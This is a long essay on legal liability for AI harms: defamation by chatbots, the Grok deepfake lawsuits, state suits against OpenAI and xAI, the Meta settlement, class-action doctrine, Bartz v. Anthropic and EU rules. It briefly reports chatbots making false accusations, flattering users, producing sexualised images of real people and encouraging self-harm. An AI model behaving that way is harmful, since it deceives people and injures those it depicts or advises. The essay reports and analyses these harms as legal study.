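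A claimant who gets past Section 230 can still lose, as Mark Walters did in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued that June. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the story as fact, because he had seen warnings about errors and soon established that it was untrue. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew of the falsehood. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no losses.

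The first and last of these reasons would not protect a company whose chatbot misled people into acting on a false statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says in a 2025 suit against Google that customers cancelled contracts after reading AI summaries that wrongly described the company as being sued by the state's attorney general. Cason's reasoning on carelessness could apply much more widely. She accepted that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and Walters had not identified a further precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. If other courts agree, a company that takes the usual steps to reduce errors and gives the usual warning will owe nothing for the false statements its chatbot still makes, however many there are.

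### The xAI class action after ten months

The women suing xAI can readily name precautions. A South Carolina woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action on 23 January 2026, three weeks after Grok altered her photograph. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists steps that it says other companies take: removing sexual material from the training data, hiring outsiders to attack the system before release, blocking suspect requests, instructing the model to refuse, and checking each finished picture before anyone sees it. The complaint alleges that xAI neglected these steps, and it quotes published instructions to Grok that by default placed no restrictions on adult sexual content.

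The reported disputes since then have mostly concerned other matters. The plaintiffs had filed an amended complaint by 1 May, according to MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026). That month xAI asked the court to make them use their real names, which would have publicly linked them to the pictures. Kim's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge refused on 30 July, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable.

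xAI also wanted to move the case to Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) gives the arguments. Since November 2024 X's terms have told users to sue in the northern district of Texas, and xAI said that the three plaintiffs who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms. Their lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which. xAI asked as well for a pause while related criminal proceedings went on. The judge turned down both requests on a Monday, apparently 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

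The case was then eight months old. By early December, more than ten months after it was filed, there was still no report of a ruling on whether xAI owed the women anything. The three plaintiffs who used X had each found altered pictures of themselves within a few days of posting a photograph.

The case now has four plaintiffs, whose circumstances already differ considerably. One posted a fully clothed photograph, and another, a man, posted a shirtless one. A third says that Grok published at least six altered pictures over two days. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child, and those images never appeared on X. Arguments about X's terms or the harm of publication might decide the other three claims, but they would not decide hers.

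Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York. In January, a federal judge there denied her an immediate order against the company but told it to explain why she should not have one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). In July, a judge refused to pause the transfer to Texas of what appears to be the same suit, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has also sued her in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by going to court in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

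PPC Land reports that in August another judge in San José kept a privacy suit against xAI in California because Grok's sign-up page and chat screen did not display the terms prominently enough to form a contract. Where a victim may sue can therefore depend on a web page's layout, and courts are deciding this separately in each case before they consider the harm.

Hutchinson describes three more suits. A Wisconsin woman sued over a picture taken when she was 14, a group in Tennessee sued over school photographs, and a Californian alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse as a small child. Two states also sued in November, bringing the total in the United States to at least seven. By comparison, an estimated 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women were made in nine days. Class actions could cover many more of the people affected, but only if judges allow a few plaintiffs to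 represent the rest.

### Can a few suits change the product for everyone?

The best argument for liability at this scale is that one family's suit can lead to a fix that protects every later user. Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their products since the suits began.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter models for minors, clearer reminders that characters are not people, and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia sued the same day |
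| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Two Texas families sued days earlier |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and says parental controls are coming | The Raines sued the same day |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing that month |
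| October 2025 | OpenAI reports a model update to improve responses about self-harm | The Raine suit and the inquiry were under way |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | Three more suits in September, the federal inquiry, a new California law, and a Senate bill the day before |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages in ChatGPT | Seven suits in November |
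| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Many claimants had blamed this model |

The sequence suggests that the lawsuits had more effect than can be shown. Neither company could have designed new safeguards on the day a family sued, though both may have known that a case was coming. A lawsuit can clearly speed up an announcement, however. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had planned to wait until its next major update to share more, but that recent cases had led it to do so immediately.

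Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the most drastic change on the list, and the company attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits probably still contributed, because much of the news was about them, and Garcia and Matthew Raine had both testified at the Senate hearing. Two families can influence a product this way without winning a judgment. But it depends on journalists and senators taking an interest, and they are more likely to do so when a child dies than when a chatbot gives a million wrong answers about refunds.

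OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o are harder to credit to lawsuits. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, the company reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. It withdrew the model in early August, also before the suit, and restored it within days for paying customers who complained. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in 2026, it said that few people still used the model. Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025, after critical press reports and the same federal inquiry, though apparently no family had sued it over a chatbot death. Several companies were making similar changes at once, so the suits look like one cause among several. They probably brought some changes forward by weeks or months, but public evidence cannot establish more than that.

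### The states sue OpenAI and SpaceX

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can enforce laws against deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim with a large enough loss to sue. The state can often seek a fixed penalty for each violation without proving that the deception injured any particular person. This avoids the need to prove causation, which makes the self-harm cases so difficult.

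Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. According to Stan, the state alleges in its 83-page complaint that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states share lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, but each sued in its own courts. Nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they may disagree.

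The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were not. Their examples include conversations that encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, dangerous medical advice, and bad tax advice, which can cause small losses that few people would sue over alone. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

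Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, on 23 November. The states allege that SpaceX misled the public about Grok's safety and promoted a "spicy" mode without proper guardrails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). These were the first state suits over Grok's sexual deepfakes, and they came almost eleven months after the images began appearing in large numbers.

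### What the states obtained from Meta

The suits against AI companies are too recent to show what attorneys general can achieve. A better guide is their case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which most of the states brought in October 2023. According to Fortune (2026), they alleged that Meta had designed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications to exploit adolescents' weaknesses, and had played down internal research linking Instagram to depression and anxiety. Four of the states went to trial on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land (2026).

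*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay $12 billion, and about $5 billion more if its rivals TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties and comparable payments. Meta has ten years to pay. Its 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, so even the full amount averages less than 1 per cent of that revenue per year.

The product changes may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes them. By default, under-18s get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that chooses posts without using personal data. It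 must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. If Meta's rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 pm to 7 am.

An independent auditor will check compliance, with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. A critic told Bansal and Hendrix that the reports will probably stay confidential, so parents may never see the figures.

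This is much closer to a safety regulation than to an ordinary award of damages. It applies to every teenager on the two apps in the participating states, whether or not their family would have sued. It took almost three years to obtain, but an individual verdict could not have set a time limit for millions of people.

Meta's settlement with the states does very little to compensate the people harmed. The payments go to the states, not to teenagers whom Instagram harmed, and the states can spend them on things like after-school programmes and youth mental health services. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, and its legislature and governor will decide how to use much of it. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. Those claimants still have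 to prove their own injuries.

Florida stayed out of the Meta settlement and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general, who had already won a jury verdict against Meta over child safety, said the deal did not go as far as what his state had secured alone. The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place and makes the less personalised feed optional. An optional feed may help few people. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, internal Meta documents showed that fewer than 2 per cent of users had adopted some safety tools, and that fewer than 1 per cent of young American users were under parental supervision. The time limits and notification blocks should help more because they apply unless a parent changes them.

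### The free-speech objection

A settlement can impose rules that a legislature could not. The lawyer Jeff Kosseff objects to the Meta deal on this ground in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (2026). He calls it "jawboning", or government pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government may not restrict itself. One of his examples is the rule on likes, which the states got Meta to accept even though a federal appeals court had blocked a similar requirement in a California law. He also objects to the duty to limit teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", which covers gambling and risky stunts, and to age checks that could make it harder for adults to use the apps anonymously.

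Defenders reply that Meta agreed to this freely. Kosseff answers that Meta was hardly free to refuse after warning that it could face up to $1.4 trillion in liability, and that it cannot give up its users' rights. He relies on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that a New York official could not use threats of enforcement to punish or suppress the National Rifle Association's views.

The comparison with that case is imperfect. The New York official allegedly pressured other companies because of the association's opinions, whereas the states sued Meta over its own design choices and statements about safety, before a judge who could have dismissed the case. The Supreme Court has also left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behavior, and some judges have relied on that open question to let state suits over addictive design continue. Kosseff's point about users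 is harder to answer, because users took no part in the case and both sides wanted the judge to approve the deal.

The objection is therefore stronger against some terms than others. A night-time block applies regardless of what a teenager wants to read, while a duty to reduce "inappropriate" material depends on what the material says. The same distinction would apply to a settlement with an AI company. States could probably require xAI to check finished pictures for undressed real people with little constitutional difficulty. An agreement about which ideas a chatbot may discuss with a 15-year-old, roughly the issue in the Habib case, would be far more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

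### Paying states to bind competitors

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes the conditional $5 billion as a bounty that a corporation pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. The money averages about $98 million for each of the 51 attorneys general. An official with that much at stake might press a weak case against YouTube, or accept poor terms from TikTok, to meet the conditions for the payment. The competitors and their users had no say in the arrangement.

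Meta (2026) defends the condition by arguing that the protections will be effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This argument has some merit, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a rule for one company may move the harm elsewhere and punish the company that accepted the rule. But the same reasoning supports a law that openly binds every company. Keller points out that Congress has not passed one and that the First Amendment bars many of the laws state legislators propose, which helps explain why states turn to settlements.

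TikTok then settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's promises on product design weaker than Meta's, although some of the wording is identical. Meta's extra payments and stricter limits depend on its rivals accepting "substantively equivalent" duties. If other states copy Alabama's terms, lawyers may have to argue over whether those terms meet that standard.

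## Can millions of claims be joined in one case?

The law lets a state attorney general negotiate for millions of people, as in the Meta settlement, but private victims need a judge's permission to sue as a group. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and the result binds everyone who doesn't opt out. If a chatbot's wrong answer costs a million people $25 each, no single loss is worth suing over, but together they make a $25 million case that can pay for years of legal work.

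### What a class must share

Federal judges decide whether to allow a class action, a step called certification, under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The class must be too large for its members to sue together by name, and they must share an important question of law or fact. The people who sue must have claims typical of the class and be able to represent it fairly. If the class wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. Certification often decides the outcome because few companies will risk a trial over a million claims at once.

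The Supreme Court has read these requirements strictly. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), it rejected a settlement between 20 asbestos companies and a class of perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. The class members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time. Some were dying and wanted money at once, while others were still healthy and needed the fund to last for decades, so the same representatives could not bargain for both. Many of the healthy members did not know they had been exposed and had no reason to read a notice about the settlement.

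In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women said that Wal-Mart had paid and promoted them less than men. The Supreme Court ruled that a shared question can justify a class action only if its answer settles something central to every claim. Wal-Mart had left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers, so the reason for passing over one woman might not apply to another.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent only 1,853 of their reports to other businesses in the period at issue. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 people could not recover damages in federal court for the false flags, because a label that stayed in TransUnion's files had not yet hurt them. By the same logic, a job applicant who was scored unfairly by a hiring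 program probably could not recover damages if no employer ever used the score.

### Managing cases together

Claims that are too different for a class action can still go before one judge. In multidistrict litigation, a panel of seven judges sends federal lawsuits that share a factual question to one court, which manages discovery and early motions for all of them. California's coordinated proceeding over ChatGPT does much the same for cases in that state's courts. Each claimant keeps a separate lawsuit, which in principle returns to its original court for trial, though most settle or fail before then.

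The judge may hold bellwether trials, which are trials of one or a few claims, to estimate what similar claims are worth. The verdicts bind only the people in those cases, but both sides use them to bargain over the rest. They can be a poor guide to what the remaining claims are worth. In litigation over 3M's military earplugs, 16 such trials produced about $265 million for 13 winning claimants, or about $20 million each. In 2023 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion for roughly 250,000 claims, or about $24,000 each. Part of the gap reflects 3M's chances on appeal and the many weak claims among the 250,000. But lawyers also tend to propose their best cases for trial, and choosing cases at random would give a better estimate.

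When the families' lawsuits go before one judge, no family has to investigate OpenAI's testing alone. This doesn't help someone who lost $25, because they still have to file a lawsuit.

### One model, many conversations

AI can make class actions easier because decisions become more uniform when one model replaces many decision-makers. If Wal-Mart had run its promotions through a single program, the women who sued it in *Dukes* could have tested the program for bias, and the result would have mattered to all of them. Tenants make a similar argument in lawsuits over RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to many landlords. The defendants answer that each landlord was free to reject the recommendation. If so, the tenants' cases would involve the same kind of individual decisions that defeated the class action in *Dukes*.

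Personalised output makes claims harder to join. A web page shows every customer the same refund deadline, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the customer typed. Developers also add some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If the claim is that the company deceived people, a court may have to read each conversation. Human sales staff also vary in what they tell customers, so a chatbot creates a new obstacle only where it replaces something more uniform, such as a web page.

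Of the four kinds of harm, biased hiring software is the most promising for a class action, because one program scored everyone. But proving bias does not show which 5 of the 55 rejected women in the earlier example would have passed without it. Running their applications through a fair program would not show this either, since two equally fair programs can reject different people.

Whether people with small losses can sue together depends largely on whether the same error harmed them. If a chatbot gave everyone the same wrong deadline, the class would have a clear question in common, and the company might be able to identify from its logs who read the answer. Users harmed by a million unrelated mistakes would share little except the model, and a court would not call the company careless merely because its model is sometimes wrong.

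A judge could certify a class of the people in Grok's pictures only for the shared questions about xAI's safeguards. Courts would still have to decide identity, consent and damages later, which would take up most of their time. Self-harm cases are the least suited to a class action, because the victims' histories differ as much as those in *Amchem*, and their families can usually find a lawyer without a class.

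### Changing what claimants must prove

Legislators could make these cases easier to join by holding developers liable for decisions they make before anyone uses their systems. In copyright cases, for example, whether a company copied a library of books to train its model is largely the same question for every author. But each book must be compared separately with the model's answers to see if they reproduce it, and the result may depend on whether a user deliberately provoked the copying. Legislators could similarly hold a chatbot company liable for releasing a model without a required safeguard. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination by their systems, though only the attorney general could sue.

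The drawback of this approach is that developers may pay for conduct they cannot see or control. If an employer ignores the instructions for a hiring program, the employer can correct the mistake more easily than the developer can, but has less reason to do so if the developer pays. Ball's objection about telephone companies is stronger here than it was for xAI.

A law can also relax the requirement to prove causation, for example by giving a fixed sum to everyone on whom a company used a forbidden tool, whatever the result. One job applicant in Massachusetts sued the pharmacy chain CVS on this basis, arguing that AI analysis of video interviews was an illegal lie-detector test. On that argument, every applicant who took the interview would have had the same claim, whether or not they were hired.

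Fixed sums can bear no relation to the harm. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion under an Illinois privacy law for scanning the fingerprints of about 9,500 workers, because each scan counted as a separate violation. In 2024, Illinois limited each worker to one recovery. Under *TransUnion*, people without a real injury also cannot collect such sums in federal court.

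In the 1980s, the law professor David Rosenberg proposed a more proportionate remedy for harm from toxic chemicals. The company would pay for the harm it did to the group, and the members would share the money according to the probability that it harmed them. Suppose an employer's bias deprived five of 55 rejected women of a chance at a job, each chance was worth $22,000, and no one can tell which five were harmed. The employer would pay $110,000, and each of the 55 women would receive $2,000. The employer would then bear the full cost of its bias, as Shavell's theory requires. But the five women would receive only an eleventh of their loss, and the other 50 would receive money for a loss they did not suffer. Courts have been reluctant to adopt this approach without legislation.

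### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The class action with the best result against an AI company so far avoided nearly all of these problems. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that acquiring pirated copies was not. The next month he certified a class for the piracy claims alone, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains, and set a trial for 1 December.

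Courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so certification put Anthropic's theoretical liability above $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. In August 2025, the two sides agreed that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, and destroy the pirated files. The class gave up its claims over past copying but kept any claims about what Anthropic's models produce.

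Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the administrator had sent notices to 594,945 potential class members. By 16 April, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the works covered. The share was 54 per cent in the lawyers' filing of 19 March, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, so many claims arrived close to the 30 March deadline. The final count was 449,731 works, or 93 per cent.

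Only 350 class members, with 1,802 works between them, validly opted out by the deadline. Several of them have sued for individual awards, and Anthropic wants to bring their claims back into *Bartz*, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, which was 6.8 per cent of the fund and 3.75 times the value of their hours at their usual rates. With other expenses and a reserve for administration, the deductions come to about $122 million. That leaves around 92 per cent of the *Bartz* fund for authors and publishers. By Shavell's estimates, victims in ordinary lawsuits receive at most half of the total cost. The 92 per cent is slightly too high for a direct comparison because it excludes Anthropic's own legal costs.

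Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion in three instalments by 19 August. In its *Status Report* (2026), Class Counsel put the first payment at $2,203.56 per work and promised it by 15 November. But authors and publishers had to agree on how to divide the money for each book. Hershberger's *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (2026) reported problems with the notices that set out their shares. The administrator extended the first period for resolving disagreements from 30 to 60 days (Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website). The Authors Guild then expected payments for undisputed works in the week of 23 November, 27 months after the lawsuit began.

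The last $450 million was due by September 2027 or within 30 days of Anthropic going public, whichever came first. Anthropic went public in mid-November, so the money should arrive by mid-December. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates a second payment of about $930, which would bring the total to slightly above $3,000. An author who accepts the standard equal split with a publisher will receive about half of that.

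### Why a list of books made the difference

Everyone in the class owned rights in a book on a fixed list. Each book had a standard identification number and a US copyright registration, which is evidence of ownership. Anthropic had copied every book the same way, by downloading it from one of two pirate libraries. Copyright law sets a minimum award for registered works, so no owner had to prove a loss. The court could define the class by the list, and the administrator could look up the owners' addresses.

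The list left out many of the more than 7 million pirated copies that Alsup had found Anthropic downloaded. Many were duplicates, but the class also excluded books that nobody had registered in time. The owners of those books can still sue, but only outside the class and often without a right to the fixed awards. The 93 per cent claim rate therefore applies only to the owners whose cases were easiest to prove.

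That claim rate also counts books rather than people, so if a publisher claimed a book, the book counted as claimed and its author would be paid too. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 study of 149 consumer settlements is a more typical benchmark. It found a median claim rate of 9 per cent, and an average of 4 per cent when weighted by the number of people who received notice. Campaigns that relied on email had lower claim rates than those that sent a claim form by post.

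At a 4 per cent claims rate, only 40,000 of the million people who lost $25 would ask for their money. The company can still have an incentive to take care if it pays a fixed sum and cannot take back what nobody claims, as in *Bartz*. The compensation then goes to the few who apply, or sometimes to a charity. If the company pays only those who claim, a low claims rate also weakens its incentive to take care.

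An AI company could sometimes use its logs to list the people affected, such as everyone who received the wrong deadline. This is much harder for sexualised images, because the logs identify the person who asked for the picture but may not identify the person in it.

### Trying a sample of the claims

When there are too many individual questions, a court could try a random sample and apply the average result to everyone. In the best-known example, *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, victims of torture, execution and disappearance under the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos sued his estate in Hawaii. A computer picked 137 of 9,541 claims at random, and a court-appointed expert investigated them and found six invalid. The jury largely followed his recommendations, and the court reduced the total for the remaining claims to account for invalid claims among them. A federal appeals court upheld the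 compensation of about $766 million in 1996, by two votes to one.

Six of the 137 sampled claims were invalid, or 4.4 per cent, but with a sample that small the true rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent. That uncertainty is tolerable for setting a total, but harder to defend to someone whose injury is much worse than the average.

In *Cimino v. Raymark*, a Texas judge, Robert Parker, faced 2,298 asbestos claims and calculated that trying them would take six and a half years even at 30 a month. He had juries decide 160 cases across five diseases, then gave each remaining claimant the average award for their disease. An appeals court rejected this method in 1998, holding that Texas law and the constitutional right to a jury required a separate decision for each claimant on whether exposure caused the disease and how much to award in damages.

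The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Dukes*, where it rejected what it called "Trial by Formula". Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, it let workers at a pork plant use 744 timed observations to estimate how long they spent putting on protective gear. Tyson had kept no records, and any worker could have relied on the same study in an individual suit. Evidence from a sample is therefore acceptable if it would help prove each member's own case, which a sample of verdicts would not do.

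The fairness objection is that a defendant may pay people it did not injure, while a badly injured claimant receives too little. Michael Saks and Peter Blanck replied in *Justice Improved* (1992) that individual trials are less accurate than they appear, because a different jury might have given a very different award. Averaging many verdicts cancels out much of this error. If juries typically miss the right amount by J, and claims typically differ from the average by D, then an average taken from n trials will typically miss a claimant's true loss by:

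√(D² + (D² + J²)/n)

Suppose a court tries 100 cases and gives every claimant the average award. If a jury typically misses a claim's true value by $30,000, and true values typically differ from their average by $10,000, the average award misses by about $10,500, while separate trials miss by $30,000. If true values typically differ from their average by $60,000 instead, the average award misses by about $60,400, about twice the error of separate trials. The calculation assumes that juries are right on average.

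Sampling would work far better for a million people with similar losses from the same wrong answer than for families whose relatives had different conversations and histories. It would also need protection against fraud, because guaranteeing everyone the average award attracts weak claims and encourages people with strong ones to opt out. Claims facilities outside the courts have more freedom to use samples than judges do.

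### Arbitration clauses

Many users give up their right to join a class when they create an account. Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, and companies usually combine it with a class waiver, which makes each user bring a claim alone. The Supreme Court upheld such waivers in consumer contracts in 2011. ChatGPT's terms contain both, according to *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It discusses a May 2026 privacy suit on behalf of millions of users, by the plaintiff's estimate.

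Lawyers have used these arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them by filing thousands of individual claims at once, a tactic called mass arbitration. The company has to pay fees on each claim. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers separately. At $1,900 each, the filing fees alone came to about $9.5 million. Companies have since added rules for handling such claims in batches, and ChatGPT's terms also cover mass arbitration. But in 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Ticketmaster procedure that could apply rulings from a few test cases to people who had no say in them. Even when mass arbitration works, each claimant has to sign up, so it cannot help people who never notice their loss.

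xAI has recently lost an attempt to rely on its own clause. Devin Rose says that a $30 subscription to Grok renewed without clear warning and that he paid for three more months, a loss of $90. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that on 22 October Judge Noël Wise refused to send his proposed class action to arbitration. The notice of xAI's terms was at the very bottom of the sign-up page, and Rose had no reason to read that far once he had chosen to sign up by email. Wise adopted the reasoning of the August ruling that had kept a privacy suit against xAI in California.

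Such victories may not last. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that xAI could easily correct the page, for instance by placing the notice above the sign-up buttons. A California court sent a children's privacy suit against the games company Roblox to arbitration because Roblox's notice was conspicuous, according to the National Law Review's *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026). But clear notice does not always save an arbitration clause. In August, an appeals court ruled against the rent-payment company Entrata even though users had ticked a box to accept its terms, according to Goldman's blog. The court found Entrata's promise to arbitrate empty because the company could change the terms whenever it liked.

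Users who defeat an arbitration clause may still lose in court. A California judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT subscribers into arbitration over its cloud deal with OpenAI, but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Someone who has never used X or Grok has not agreed to their terms, so an arbitration clause will seldom stop her from suing over a picture. People who lose money because of a chatbot's wrong answer are nearly always its users, so these clauses are the biggest obstacle to the small claims that depend most on class actions.

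### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point American courts still dispute. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown is likely.

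The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own. A family could therefore use it after a suicide, and the subject of a sexualised image could use it if the image made her ill. Humiliation without a diagnosis, a missed refund or a lost chance of a job would not be enough. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025, so most claims for harm outside the first directive depend on national law or other EU rules.

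The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved bodies, mainly consumer associations, sue on behalf of groups of consumers. These bodies can seek injunctions and compensation under dozens of EU laws, including those on product liability, unfair commercial practices and data protection. An association could therefore sue over a chatbot's misleading refund advice, even though the Product Liability Directive does not cover the resulting loss.

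Each country decides whether its residents join automatically or have to register. The Netherlands generally includes them unless they opt out, while Germany requires them to register. If only 4 per cent of the million people with a $25 loss registered, the German case would be worth $1 million, and the company would have little to fear. The directive also bars punitive damages. It generally makes the loser pay the winner's costs, so a small association may be unable to risk suing.

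A rejected job applicant is probably not a consumer under the directive. Dutch law also allows group actions for non-consumer claims, so she might be able to join one there, but the directive does not require other member states to allow them.

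## What happens when mass claims go to a claims facility?

Even after a lawsuit wins money for a million people, someone must decide who receives how much. A claims facility does this by assessing and paying claims outside ordinary trials after a mass injury. Governments, courts and companies have all created such facilities, sometimes before anyone had won a lawsuit.

Most claims facilities follow similar steps. The founders decide which injuries, dates and places are covered and what proof is enough. Staff register each claim, look for duplicates and check it against records that the claimant did not write, such as payrolls or border-crossing lists. If the claim passes, staff look up the payment in a payment grid, a table that sets the amount from a few facts, such as the type of injury and the victim's age. If there are too many claims of one kind to read, staff examine a random sample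 and apply the result to the rest. The facility then pays, and most facilities let claimants appeal.

The grid for deaths in the September 11 attacks is a simple example. The fund allowed $250,000 for each victim's pain and suffering and $100,000 more for a spouse and for each dependant, so a widow with two children started from $550,000. It then added lost earnings, using tables of age, income and family size. Nobody had to argue about the value of a particular victim's life unless the family asked for a hearing.

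### The claims against Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out seven months later. The UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for all direct losses, and Iraq accepted this. In 1991 the Council created the UN Compensation Commission to work out who had lost what and to pay them from Iraq's oil revenue. Governments collected their citizens' claims and filed them together. By the time of its final report, the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022), it had decided almost 2.7 million. The UN Compensation Commission publishes the totals for each category, which come to this:

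| Category | Losses covered | Claims submitted | Successful claims | Awarded | Share of the sum sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Having to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 923,158 | 852,499 | $3.15 billion | 91% |
| B | Serious injury, or a death in the family | 5,734 | 3,935 | $13 million | 67% |
| C | Individual losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | 672,452 | $5.19 billion | 45% |
| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | 10,343 | $3.35 billion | 20% |
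| E | Losses of companies | 6,694 | 4,105 | $26.6 billion | 31% |
| F | Losses of governments and international bodies, including environmental damage | 393 | 285 | $14.1 billion | 6% |

Claimants asked for $352.5 billion in all and received $52.4 billion, about 15 per cent. Claims by governments account for most of the gap. Most of the failed claims in category C came from a bundle of about 1.24 million that Egypt's central bank submitted over money Egyptian workers in Iraq had tried to send home. Only 223,817 claims in that bundle succeeded, compared with about 91 per cent of all other claims.

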